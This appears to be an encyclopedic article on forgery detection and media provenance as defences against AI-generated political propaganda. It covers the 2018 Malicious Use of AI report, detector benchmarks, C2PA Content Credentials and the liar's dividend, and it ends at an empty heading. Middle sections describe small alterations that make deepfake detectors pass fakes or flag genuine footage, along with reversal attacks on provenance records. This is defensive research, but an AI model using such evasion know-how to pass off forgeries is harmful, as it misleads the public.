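# Forgery detection and media authentication as defences against AI propaganda

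## What the 2018 report proposed against AI propaganda

Forgery detection and media authentication are technical defences against fabricated pictures, video and sound. Forgery detection means examining a file for signs that someone made or altered it artificially. Media authentication means giving a genuine recording proof of its origin, so that viewers can check who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. Both became politically important in the late 2010s, when machine learning began to produce convincing faces and voices cheaply. People who work on the problem disagree about whether the main defence is catching forgeries, proving what is genuine, or the checking that journalists, platforms and election bodies do.

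*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) set out early versions of all three ideas. The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017 and chaired by Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On the first day, participants discussed possible attacks and then possible defences. On the second, according to an appendix, a smaller group voted on which measures looked useful and tractable, to focus the writing.

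*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was published a year later with 26 authors. They came from the two university institutes, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a US think-tank) and several other institutions. Hundreds of news outlets covered the report, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters.

The 2018 report sorts threats into three domains. Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems, and physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, for example with drones. Brundage and colleagues define a threat to political security as a use of AI that endangers a society's ability to hold "truthful, free, and productive discussions about matters of public importance" and to carry out broadly just and beneficial policies by legitimate means. This definition covers state surveillance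 as well as propaganda. The report considers only deliberate misuse, and only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, which means by around the start of 2023.

### The propaganda scenarios

Brundage and colleagues sketched five ways to use AI for propaganda. A forger makes a realistic video of a state leader saying something inflammatory. A campaign sends personalised messages to voters in swing districts. Operators use software to map a social network and find its most influential members, then approach them with malicious offers or target them with disinformation. Bots flood a channel with false or distracting material until real information becomes hard to find. Someone exploits a media platform's curation algorithms to steer users towards some content and away from the rest. The researchers did not offer these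 as firm forecasts, and they noted that some of their scenarios were already happening on a small scale.

Of the threats on this list, only the fabricated video of a leader depends on a forged recording. A flood of noise can consist entirely of genuine clips, and a personalised message may contain no picture or sound. Even a perfect forgery detector would therefore not address much of the list, which is one reason the report proposed such a wide range of countermeasures.

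The cost of labour matters to all five. Attackers have usually had to choose between sending crude messages to many people and tailored messages to a few, because tailoring takes skilled labour. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease that trade-off, but they noted that propaganda does not need AI and that most political bots at the time ran on simple automation or were controlled in large groups by people. Bots had appeared to try to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election, and there was evidence that they helped to spread false news, but it was unclear whether they changed many minds.

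### Fakes that people believe, and truths that people deny

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. The word comes from pornography that Reddit users began making in late 2017 by swapping celebrities' faces into adult videos. Brundage and colleagues used it only for face-swapping. The wider sense owes much to two law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whose *Deep Fakes* (2018) applied the label to all highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio.

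In 2018 a good recording usually settled disputes about what had happened. Investigators had used video to document war crimes in Syria, and footage of a crime could convince people even when they had no reason to trust whoever supplied it. Brundage and colleagues feared that high-quality forgeries would first exploit this habit of "seeing is believing" and then destroy it.

In the same months, a forged image of Emma González went viral, and many people believed it. González had survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018 and become a prominent voice for gun control. *Teen Vogue* published a video of her tearing up a shooting target, and someone altered a still from it so that she appeared to be tearing up the US Constitution. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron give three reasons why the damage stayed limited: the original was already in wide circulation, journalists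 were paying close attention to the Parkland students, and the forgery was poor. Better software removes the third protection, and the other two work only if a genuine version is available and someone compares the forgery with it.

Brundage and colleagues also worried that once convincing fakes are easy to make, a person incriminated by a genuine recording can call it a fake. They gave this problem one sentence and no name. Five months later, in July 2018, Chesney and Citron named the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence this way the "liar's dividend". This problem needs a different remedy. Exposing a forged tape protects the person it defames, but when a minister denies a real tape, the accuser must give the public a positive reason to accept it, and software's failure to find signs of forgery is a weak one.

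Brundage and colleagues also considered the prospect that nobody would believe anything in particular. They argued that even if bots only lower trust in what people see online, this favours political groups that thrive on distrust and authoritarian governments that want "truth" to mean whatever they announce.

### The countermeasures

The 2018 report surveys defences against these threats in a section titled "Points of Control and Existing Countermeasures", which fills about two of the report's hundred pages.

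The 2018 report's proposals against AI propaganda begin with technical tools. Researchers were already building software to detect forged images and video, and software to detect social media bots. Brundage and colleagues cite work on both in passing but do not say how accurate the tools were.

Besides detection, Brundage and colleagues proposed "certified authenticity", meaning ways to show that a recording really comes from the claimed person or organisation and that nobody tampered with it on the way. This field is now usually called provenance, the record of where a file came from and how it has been changed. Their examples were a check that a video was filmed live rather than synthesised beforehand, and PhotoProof, a cryptographic scheme for still images by Naveh and Tromer. They relied on the idea more heavily when discussing software that imitates a particular person's voice. They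 saw no obvious reason why its output should not become indistinguishable from genuine speech, unless someone designed authentication measures specially to prevent it. They seem to have expected that, at least for voices, listening for flaws would eventually fail.

The last technical tool was automated detection of false news, which checks a story's claims rather than its images. Research was under way, and a public competition, the Fake News Challenge, was meant to speed it up by producing tools for human fact-checkers.

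The report next proposes encryption, because stolen data feeds influence campaigns. Personalised propaganda relies on private information about its targets, and stolen emails can themselves become the story, as they did when hackers broke into Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The report compares that case with the 2017 French election, in which hackers also obtained emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. According to Brundage and colleagues, French law barred Macron's opponent from campaigning any further after the hack, so she could not exploit the leak and it mattered much less.

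The 2018 report's category of education and better public discourse included teaching critical thinking, policy reform proposals, an app meant to encourage constructive dialogue, and "Who Targets Me?", a program that tells citizens how much political advertisers are targeting them. The report did not estimate what any of these achieved.

The 2018 report discussed media platforms in the most detail, starting from a comparison with email spam. Most people know about scam emails and some still fall for them, so awareness alone has not solved the problem. Spam is less of a nuisance than it could be because large email providers filter it before anyone reads it. A central filter also improves with scale. Google can train one on the mail of a vast number of users, which no individual could do. Brundage and colleagues thought that social media companies were in a similar position against automated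 disinformation, because they own the channel and hold data that would help to train detection systems. These companies can also act without judging any particular message, by requiring users to prove their offline identity before opening an account or by limiting how fast an account can post.

The report's chapter on digital security identifies some weaknesses in the analogy. Centralising a defence makes it more damaging if someone compromises it. Attackers also buy commercial antivirus software and compare successive updates to learn what it misses, and a forger with access to a detector could do much the same. The report does not spell out a further difference, which is that hardly anyone wants spam, but many people want to read and share false stories that flatter their side.

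Platforms that can bury propaganda can also bury or promote anything else. Facebook had altered the news feeds of more than half a million users in an experiment on their emotions, published in 2014, and Google had said that it would rank the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik lower. Since these companies answer to shareholders, Brundage and colleagues called for public debate, transparency and "potentially regulation" to keep their control over content in line with the public interest.

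### The crackdown at Reddit

The authors had one example of a platform acting against synthetic media while they were writing. The Reddit forum r/deepfakes, which began to draw wide attention in December 2017, had more than 91,000 subscribers before it closed, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. Twitter, the image host Gfycat and the adult site Pornhub all announced bans within about a week, and Reddit followed on 7 February 2018. Reddit told the technology site Motherboard that it had split an existing rule in two, with one part covering involuntary pornography and the other sexual content involving minors, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018).

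Brundage and colleagues judged that such efforts had not fully succeeded but had probably slowed the spread of the tool and its products, "at least amongst less sophisticated actors". They offered no figures to support this guess. *Deep Fakes* gives reason to doubt that any slowdown would last. Making a deepfake takes knowledge and data, which are easy to copy, and no scarce material that a government or company could control. A desktop program called FakeApp soon let beginners make deepfakes. A New York Times reporter used it to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt, with 1,861 photographs of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and got a semi-realistic result.

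The Reddit episode is a narrower model for dealing with propaganda than the 2018 report implied. Reddit's rule was about sexual images and consent, so a fabricated speech by a prime minister would not have broken it. According to The Week, the site also said it would rely on "first-party reports" to find offending images. This plan used no forensic software and depended on victims knowing they were victims and complaining.

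### How tentative the proposals were

None of these measures appears among the four main recommendations, which are for policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, AI researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously, the field to borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and everyone to bring a wider range of people into the discussion. The four priority areas for further research do not name forgery detection or certified authenticity either. Brundage and colleagues do raise related issues in an appendix of open questions, where they ask whether the law should require bots to identify themselves and suggest that software for imitating a chosen person's voice might be too risky to publish in full.

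The make-up of the workshop may explain some of this. The authors describe the participants as experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The appendix lists nobody from a news organisation or an election authority.

The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, was bolder than the report itself. It used the phrase "clear and present danger" and warned about "cheap, highly-believable fake videos". In the report, Brundage and colleagues wrote that no existing measure had definitively addressed the problems, and that detecting misleading news and images was unsolved while the technology for generating them was advancing fast. They aimed their proposals at democracies and thought it even harder to stop authoritarian governments from exploiting AI. They also expected that protecting people from manipulation would be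 much harder than protecting computer systems from hackers. They thought defences tend to win where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the incentives of those who must adopt it. Certified authenticity needs a lot of coordination, because proof of origin is of little use if cameras do not create it or websites do not display it.

### Two claims that later evidence can test

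Despite their hedging, the authors made two statements definite enough to check. The first is that in 2018 "recording and authentication technology still has an edge over forgery technology". They gave no measurement of this edge, and instead cited the social fact that video still settled disputes. The claim is hard to reconcile with their own remark that AI could already produce still images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", though presumably they had video and sound mostly in mind. The edge could disappear if viewers and detectors can no longer tell fakes from genuine files, or if the public stops accepting genuine footage as proof even though the forensic tools still work.

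The other claim is that a general solution for authenticating media and detecting forgeries would be more useful than separate solutions for photographs, video and audio. If every type of attack needs its own defence, each defence arrives late and demands specialist skill, and its developers will probably need money from companies, philanthropists or governments. Brundage and colleagues did not claim that a general solution was possible. A single provenance standard that worked across cameras, editing programs and websites would be a step towards one, as would a detector that worked equally well on stills, film and speech. If each new generator instead requires a new detector, detector development will need continued funding.

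## Detecting forged images and video

In 2022 a video showed a fake Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Its makers had no reason to label it as AI-generated, which is why some people prioritise detection. A detector is software that scores how likely a file is to be forged or AI-generated and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. It needs no cooperation from the forger, the camera maker or the website that hosts the file. A journalist can run it on any file, including old recordings and copies that have lost every record of their origin.

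Commercial video services mark their output and block many requests to depict real politicians. Anyone can download and run an open model. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues point out in *CivicBench* (2026) that open models run on one consumer graphics card and that their output carries no mark a detector could rely on. A propagandist who wants to avoid the marks can choose an open model, and then the only technical evidence left is in the picture and the sound.

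### How a detector reaches a decision

A video detector first picks some frames from the clip, often between 8 and 32. A neural network turns each frame into features, a list of numbers that summarises textures, shapes and other patterns. The detector averages these lists or combines them in some other way, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Developers train the network on many clips labelled real or fake, adjusting the weights until the fakes tend to score higher. Nobody specifies what a forgery looks like, so the score may depend on a badly drawn jawline, or on something irrelevant such as the frame rate.

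Many detectors convert the score into a probability. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gardoș (2026) argues that this probability should be tested separately. If a detector gives a hundred images a 90% chance of being fake, about ninety of them should be fake. A detector can separate fakes from real images almost perfectly and still fail this test, in which case a human reviewer cannot tell which results to doubt.

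Researchers usually summarise a detector's skill as its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake file higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it involves no threshold, but anyone who uses the detector has to choose one. A lower threshold catches more fakes but raises the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine files that the detector wrongly flags.

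### Why most flags can be wrong

If most uploads are genuine, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 uploads, 100 of them fake, and its detector catches 80 of the fakes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine uploads. Only 80 of its 575 flags, about 14%, are correct.

Real detectors can do worse. When Cakiroglu and colleagues ran published detectors on genuine political footage, at thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the clips. If the platform's detector performed like that and still caught 80 fakes, it would flag between 1,049 and 1,495 genuine clips, and only about 5% to 7% of the clips it flagged would be fake. On footage from the US State Department, the false-alarm rates were 15.9% to 25.9%.

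The result depends as much on how common fakes are as on the detector. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by Hany Farid, a leading deepfake researcher, that half of what people widely view online is fake. If half of the 10,000 uploads were fake, the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 4,000 fakes and 250 genuine clips, and 94% of its flags would be right. A detector is therefore much more useful on clips that somebody already suspects than on everything people upload.

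Even correctly flagging a video as synthetic may not matter much. Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated that only about 39% of 1,059 videos in a database of political deepfakes showed a scene such as a speech or a press briefing, where a fake could pass as news footage. Most of the rest were satire or fantasy, such as politicians dancing. Official channels publish synthetic video too. While collecting genuine footage, the team excluded 14 clips of AI-animated portraits that the White House had uploaded.

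### From the laboratory to the field

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is the standard warning against relying on laboratory scores. Nuria Chandra and colleagues built this test set from deepfakes that circulated during 2024. Open-source detectors' AUC was 45% to 50% lower on it than on academic tests, according to Miyachi and Uys's *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The best open-source detectors, used as supplied, scored 0.56 on images and 0.63 on video, while the best commercial detectors scored 0.90 and 0.79.

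In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University ran a similar test using only political images and videos. They collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States, including some genuine ones that people had called fake. Ten paid annotators judged each item, and specialists in political deepfakes rechecked the doubtful cases. The best academic detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Three detectors from a US defence research programme did much worse, perhaps because nobody had kept them up to date.

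Some commercial tools did well on images. Reality Defender classified 93.5% of them correctly, and four of the nine image tools were more accurate than simply calling every image fake. None of the three commercial video tools was more accurate than calling every video fake. That rule would have been right about 82% of the time, because about 82% of the videos were fake, while the best tool was right 77% of the time. The comparison is harsh, since the rule would also flag every genuine video, and the set contained only about 30 genuine videos.

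A tool with a relatively good AUC can still perform poorly in everyday use. Hive Moderation had the best AUC of the three tools on video, 0.78, but it missed 66% of the fakes at the standard threshold. (*Fit for Purpose?* describes this figure as a tendency to call real videos fake, but that does not fit the tool's overall accuracy.) A better threshold would have helped, but users would need clips they already knew to be real or fake to find it. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, reached an AUC of 0.85 on video, higher than any of the purpose-built tools. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots gain partly from looking things up online, which is closer to fact-checking than to forensics.

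*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, a June 2026 audit, offers one explanation for the gap between laboratory and field performance. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained only a simple linear classifier on features from unmodified general-purpose models, which had learned from ordinary video, images or speech without deepfake labels. They argue that if this classifier works nearly as well as a purpose-built detector, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of forensic skill.

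The simple classifier worked nearly as well as purpose-built detectors. On a video benchmark with 31 generators, it reached an AUC of 0.885 after training on fakes from just one of them. The best purpose-built detector, Effort, reached 0.898. On face images the scores were 0.797 and 0.830, and on speech only one of the leading single systems beat the simple classifier. Fakes tended to be easier to catch when their features resembled those of the fakes used in training, so a benchmark full of similar generators inflates every detector's score. Pagon and colleagues audited only one main benchmark for each medium. Three of the four authors work at Drexel University and the other at Adobe Research, whose parent company sells image-generation tools and promotes provenance records.

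A detector can be useful to a platform without understanding forgery, as long as it catches new fakes, so the audit is less damaging to detection than it may look. But new fakes may come from generators unlike those in the benchmark, and the detector may miss them.

### People and detectors on new fakes

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DF26* with seven recent generators. They started from 271 genuine five-second clips, each showing one person speaking to a webcam, in an official statement or in a studio interview. A language model described each clip, and the generators produced 2,420 matching fakes from the descriptions or from a clip's first frame. The team removed the sound and rejected clips with captions or logos so that neither viewers nor software could rely on these clues.

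The study's volunteers, about 118 people by the team's estimate and mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the genuine clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They did much better on fakes from two other recent datasets, recognising 74.5% and 69.8%. They caught only 25.2% of the fakes that one open generator, LTX 2.3, made from a first frame. They wrongly called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so the generator's output was in effect indistinguishable from real footage to them. The clips were silent and had no context, which made the test harder than what most people face online, but the comparison with the older fakes is fair because the conditions were the same.

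The nine detectors were all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs on DF26 ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. One detector that had scored 0.94 on a recent set of face forgeries scored 0.50 on DF26. The version of Effort that the team tested came last, although Effort had led the video benchmark in the June audit. However, three detectors scored about 0.80 or better on the LTX clips, which fooled people most. They must have used traces that viewers could not see, which is the best argument in the study for using detectors.

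Shykula and colleagues blame much of the failure on old training data. They retrained the strongest detector on official statements from a single new generator and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. Training on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82, and it scored at least 0.93 on three commercial generators absent from its training data. Training on clips from Wan 2.2 made almost no difference, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered the average. Newer data can therefore help a great deal, but nobody can yet predict which data will. European Commission funding supported the research. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the US company Hover, and two others helped to develop the detector that performed best.

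### Keeping a detector current

In July 2026 Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Defenders of detection reply that antivirus software has the same problem, and that its makers deal with it by releasing updates.

Miyachi and Uys make the most detailed case for this approach. Both work for BitMind, which sells the detector they evaluate. BitMind draws on an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for generating fakes that fool current detectors, and others submit detectors to catch them. The company builds its product from the winning entries and the new fakes.

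The researchers froze one version, dated 15 April 2026, and ran it on nineteen public datasets. On Deepfake-Eval-2024 it scored 0.915 on images, within sampling error of the best earlier commercial result, and 0.822 on video, slightly better than the best earlier commercial result. They also compared successive versions on a fixed set of videos from recent generators. The AUC rose from 0.864 for the November 2025 version to 0.904 in January and 0.936 in April. The later versions had trained on other clips from those generators, so the increase shows how fast the company catches up with new generators but gives little evidence of how well the detector works on generators absent from its training data.

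A stricter test used 17,039 fake videos that participants generated more than two months after the April version was frozen. The detector caught 80% of them. The set contained no genuine videos, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes when it was limited to flagging 1% of genuine videos. At that limit, on the imagined platform with 10,000 uploads, it would raise 99 false alarms and miss 76 of the 100 fakes.

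The detector also struggled with images in which software had replaced only one region. For four generators that make such edits, it caught 41% to 53% of fakes at its standard threshold. The forged picture of Emma González was this kind of partial edit. BitMind keeps the detector's weights private but has published its testing code. Miyachi and Uys deserve some credit for reporting the 24% figure and for citing an independent audit that found BitMind and other public tools missed many fakes.

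### Hiding fakes and framing real footage

All these tests used files that nobody had altered to defeat the detector, but propagandists have good reason to alter theirs. They can alter a fake so that a detector classifies it as genuine, which is called evasion, or alter genuine footage so that it is flagged as fake, which is called framing. Framing is more awkward for a defence against propaganda because it helps people who want to deny the truth. In 2025 Donald Trump said a video from the White House was AI-generated after his own staff had said it was real. A politician in that position could point to a framed copy and the detector's result as evidence. Provenance signals are open to similar attacks.

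Cakiroglu and colleagues built CivicBench, released in November 2026, to measure both. It contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians, which the academic team can share freely because they are designed to show no real person. Eight open generators each produced one clip from each of the same 1,350 prompts, which cover speeches, protests, debates and six other kinds of scene. CivicBench also includes 2,632 genuine clips, most of which show demonstrations or come from official US and Russian sources, including the White House and the Kremlin.

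Published detectors did poorly on CivicBench even before anyone altered the clips. The team trained most of them on a general video benchmark, and their AUCs on CivicBench ranged from 0.448 to 0.781. Two scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate real clips as more suspicious than fakes, partly because of differences in frame rate.

The researchers then made alterations small enough to be hard to see. With the smallest alterations tested, each of the six detectors without special protection flagged at most 4.5% of the generated clips. In the framing test, alterations of the same size made four of the six flag nearly every genuine clip, while the other two flagged 35% and 77%. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, which few forgers would, but access to the scores alone was enough to defeat at least one detector. This supports the concern in the 2018 report about attackers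 who test their work against commercial antivirus products.

### Can detectors be hardened?

Supporters of detection can reply that these detectors were never trained on attacks. Cakiroglu and colleagues address this themselves with Tau-Anchor, a detector they trained on altered clips, both real and fake. The table compares it with the best unprotected detector and the best earlier detector built to resist attacks. "Doubled" alterations are twice as large as the smallest, and each threshold allows 5% false alarms on unaltered clips.

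| Detector | AUC, unaltered | Fakes flagged, unaltered | Fakes flagged, smallest alterations | Fakes flagged, doubled | Genuine clips flagged, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unprotected | 0.781 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Best earlier hardened | 0.774 | 39% | 34% | 29% | 30% |
| Tau-Anchor | 0.941 | 78% | 73% | 67% | 14% |

It works by comparing two distances, which the team calls margin and reach. A clip's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. The attack's reach is the furthest that an alteration of a given size can move the score towards the threshold. If the margin is larger than the reach, the clip keeps its label. Otherwise, the attacker can flip it.

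A developer can therefore reduce how far alterations move a detector's scores, or make fakes score further above the threshold. Tau-Anchor does both. It starts from a general-purpose image model already trained on altered pictures, so small alterations move its scores less. Its training also raises the scores of the fakes nearest the threshold, since those are the first to be missed. The first change matters more. The team found that the shift in score grows almost in proportion to the size of the alteration, so a test with small alterations can predict, to within 11 percentage points, what share of clips will keep their labels when the alterations are four times as large.

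Tau-Anchor also wrongly flagged 6.4% of genuine political clips at the threshold fixed in training, close to its 5% target. But the example of the 10,000 uploads assumed a detector about this good, which caught 80 fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate, and most of its flags were still wrong.

When the alterations are doubled, Tau-Anchor misses a third of all fakes, including those it would miss anyway, and still flags only 40% of clips from one generator, LTX-Video. When the alterations are four times the smallest size, it wrongly flags 22% of genuine clips. Its AUC was also far lower on the official statements in DF26 (0.715) than on its home benchmark (0.941), though the best published detector reached only 0.462 on the same statements. The researchers designed both CivicBench and Tau-Anchor, but they have released the clips and code so that others can check the results.

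Training data remains the largest weakness. When the team trained Tau-Anchor on an older benchmark built with four generators from 2023, its AUC on CivicBench fell to 0.791, about the same as published detectors with the same training. Hardening makes a detector more difficult to fool, but its developers still have to collect new fakes and retrain it as new generators appear.

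## Proving where genuine media came from

Supporters of authentication want a defence that keeps working as generators improve. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Software checks the signature mathematically, without judging whether the picture looks real, so more realistic forgeries do not weaken it. Authentication also does not require forgers to cooperate, because only people with genuine footage need to sign. They have a reason to do so, since a signature lets them answer anyone who calls the footage fake.

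Mounir Ibrahim served as a US diplomat in Syria and now works for Truepic, a company that sells image authentication. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (2026), he argues that consequential decisions should rest on images authenticated at the moment of capture. He doubts that AI will learn to spot every deception, partly because it cannot reliably detect crude fakes made without AI, such as a picture with a changed date or place. A digital signature added at capture would expose these changes too, if the camera signed the date and place along with the picture.

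### The video from the White House window

In September 2025 a video spread online of someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs White House window. A White House official told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance while the president was away. Hours later Donald Trump said that the video was "probably AI-generated" (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). He argued that the windows do not open. According to Newsday (2025), he added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

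The speaker was describing the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss genuine media as fake, and he could benefit from it himself. Hany Farid examined the video and found consistent shadows, natural movement in the flags and no watermark from an AI generator. His findings support the video's authenticity, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against such denials.

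If the phone had signed the video and Instagram, where it first appeared, had passed the record on, anyone could have checked what type of device recorded it and when. The episode shows that a politician saw the excuse as useful, but not how many people believed him, or whether those who did would have cared about a signature, given that his own staff's statement had not settled the matter.

### Liveness checks and PhotoProof

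The 2018 report cited two techniques for certifying authenticity. One, by Rahman and colleagues, was a liveness check for phone videos. While the phone films, its motion sensors record how it moves. Software then estimates the camera's movement from the frames and compares it with the sensor readings. If someone submits an old or synthetic clip as fresh footage, the two should not match. The check fails if a forger can fabricate matching readings, and it does not detect staged scenes.

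The other was PhotoProof, which Naveh and Tromer published in 2016 to solve a problem with ordinary signatures. A signature covers the exact data in a file, so even an innocent crop breaks it. With PhotoProof, someone first fixes a set of permitted edits, such as cropping, rotating and adjusting brightness. The camera signs the original picture. After each edit, software attaches a short mathematical proof of this claim about the edited picture *P*:

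*There is an original O with a valid camera signature, and P = eₙ(…e₂(e₁(O))), where every edit e₁ to eₙ is permitted.*

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the original, and a later editor can extend it. The proof reveals nothing about the parts an editor cropped out, which could matter if they showed a bystander's face. However, the prototype took about five minutes to produce a proof for a 128-by-128-pixel picture, far smaller than any press photograph. Cryptographers have since made such proofs much faster, but the industry settled on a simpler method, in which the editing software records its edits and signs the record.

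### One photograph, from camera to reader

That method is the basis of the open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft helped to found. Its records are known publicly as Content Credentials. The standard covers images, audio and video, so it comes closer than any detector to the general solution that Brundage and colleagues hoped for. It was on a fast track to become an international standard when American and allied cyber agencies issued guidance on it in January 2025, according to the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*.

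Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a protest. The camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the picture. It also records claims about the picture, such as that a camera captured it at a certain time. It puts the hash and the claims into a manifest, signs the manifest with a secret key stored in its chip, and attaches the signed manifest to the image file.

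In the newsroom, an editor crops the picture, and the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing program therefore creates a second manifest with a new hash, a note of the crop and a reference to the original, and signs it with its own key. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, describes a similar chain of signatures for video. Unlike PhotoProof, this chain doesn't prove that the program only cropped the picture, so the reader has to trust the program's maker.

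The newspaper then posts the picture on a social media platform, which will probably resize and compress it, changing the data again. Many websites also discard attached records. *Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, describes a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms consider adding their own manifest when they transform an upload, which would keep the chain intact.

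Finally, when a reader opens the record, their software looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signer has a valid certificate and is on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the picture's hash to compare it with the signed one. If every check passes, the reader can see which camera took the picture, who cropped it and who published it.

A valid manifest proves that the named signer's key produced the last signature and that the file has not changed since, but not that the claims inside are accurate or that the scene was what it seemed. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged protest just as it would one of a real protest. As Young and colleagues put it, trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. A signature therefore helps a newspaper with a reputation to protect more than it helps an unknown witness with a phone.

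### Recovering a lost manifest

Files often lose their manifests. One way to recover them is to watermark the file by hiding an identification number in small changes to the pixels or sound. A decoder can usually read the number even after compression or cropping, and software can use it to find a copy of the manifest stored online.

The second is a fingerprint, which adds nothing to the file. Software reduces the picture to a rough summary and turns that into a short code. A slightly altered copy should give the same code or a similar one, so the software can look for a match in a database and find the manifest stored with it. But two different pictures can produce matching codes, so a person should check each match. Storing the material needed for these checks makes fingerprinting expensive at scale.

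Young and colleagues examined what happens when a company combines all three methods. They listed three possible results for the manifest check, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint, and found 60 combinations that could arise after edits, errors and attacks. Only 20 of these give high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's claims are unchanged.

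All 20 combinations depend on a matching hash. Either the attached manifest is valid and matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches it. The proportion doesn't measure how often the system succeeds, because the combinations are not equally likely. Young and colleagues expect that most files will have no usable record until many more companies adopt C2PA.

Recovering the newspaper's record of the protest photograph also proves less if the hashes don't match. If the platform compresses the picture and drops the manifest, a watermark can still lead to the record, but the hashes will differ. Software can then show that the picture probably derives from the signed one, but not whether someone compressed it or replaced a face. Young and colleagues would show this kind of result only to forensic investigators, who know how to treat it as a lead, and not to the general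 public.

### When a true record misleads

Young and colleagues are most worried about what they call reversal attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. The first kind resembles attacks that make detectors flag genuine clips as fake, but it can work even when every statement in the provenance record is true. Many ordinary photographs now pass through software that uses AI for minor touch-ups. If a website reduces a detailed record to the words "made with AI", a trivial edit can discredit the whole picture. In the second kind, a signed record that falsely says a camera captured the image can make a fake seem genuine.

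The study's main remedy is a better display. A website could show which part of the picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original, so that readers can judge whether the edit matters. Those who run the list of trusted signers also have to remove stolen or compromised certificates quickly. The study did not test such displays on readers, so the benefit is reasonable to expect but unmeasured.

Microsoft also compared the methods' likely effects on 14 risks, including disinformation and the liar's dividend. It expected each method to do little to reduce harm from some of these risks, although Young and colleagues do not say which ones. They also expect states and other sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. These admissions carry some weight because Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success.

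### Can readers trust the camera?

The 60 combinations assume that a company creates and signs the file in a well-protected data centre, which fits an AI image service better than a photographer in the street. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can deliver high-confidence results only if it has a secure chip that isolates signing from the rest of the device. Personal computers are even harder to secure because their owners can change any program that runs on them. Modern phones are more secure because they can detect tampering with the operating system and protect programs from one another.

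Several manufacturers have begun to make devices that digitally sign pictures as they are taken. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Leica, Canon and Nikon, and Rubinlake adds Samsung's Galaxy S25.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025 and then discovered a flaw in the signing process. According to *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, from the photography website Fstoppers, the company revoked the affected certificates and suspended the service, which it had not restored by early 2026. Photographers who had bought the camera partly for its signatures could no longer sign their photos, though supporters can say that revocation worked as intended, since checking software could reject the compromised certificates. Fstoppers also notes that signing certificates come from a few commercial suppliers, with no free or cheap option for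 independent photojournalists.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the C2PA specifications in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and found that the standard does not achieve the security goals claimed for it. They consider it unready for journalism or legal evidence. If they are right, secure chips in cameras would not be enough, because some of the faults are in the rules that every camera and checking program follows.

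The coalition began to certify products and certificate suppliers in 2025, and version 2.3 of the standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device is. A reader could then tell a picture signed in a protected chip from one signed on an ordinary laptop, but there is no agreed way yet to show this difference to the public.

### What platforms do with the records

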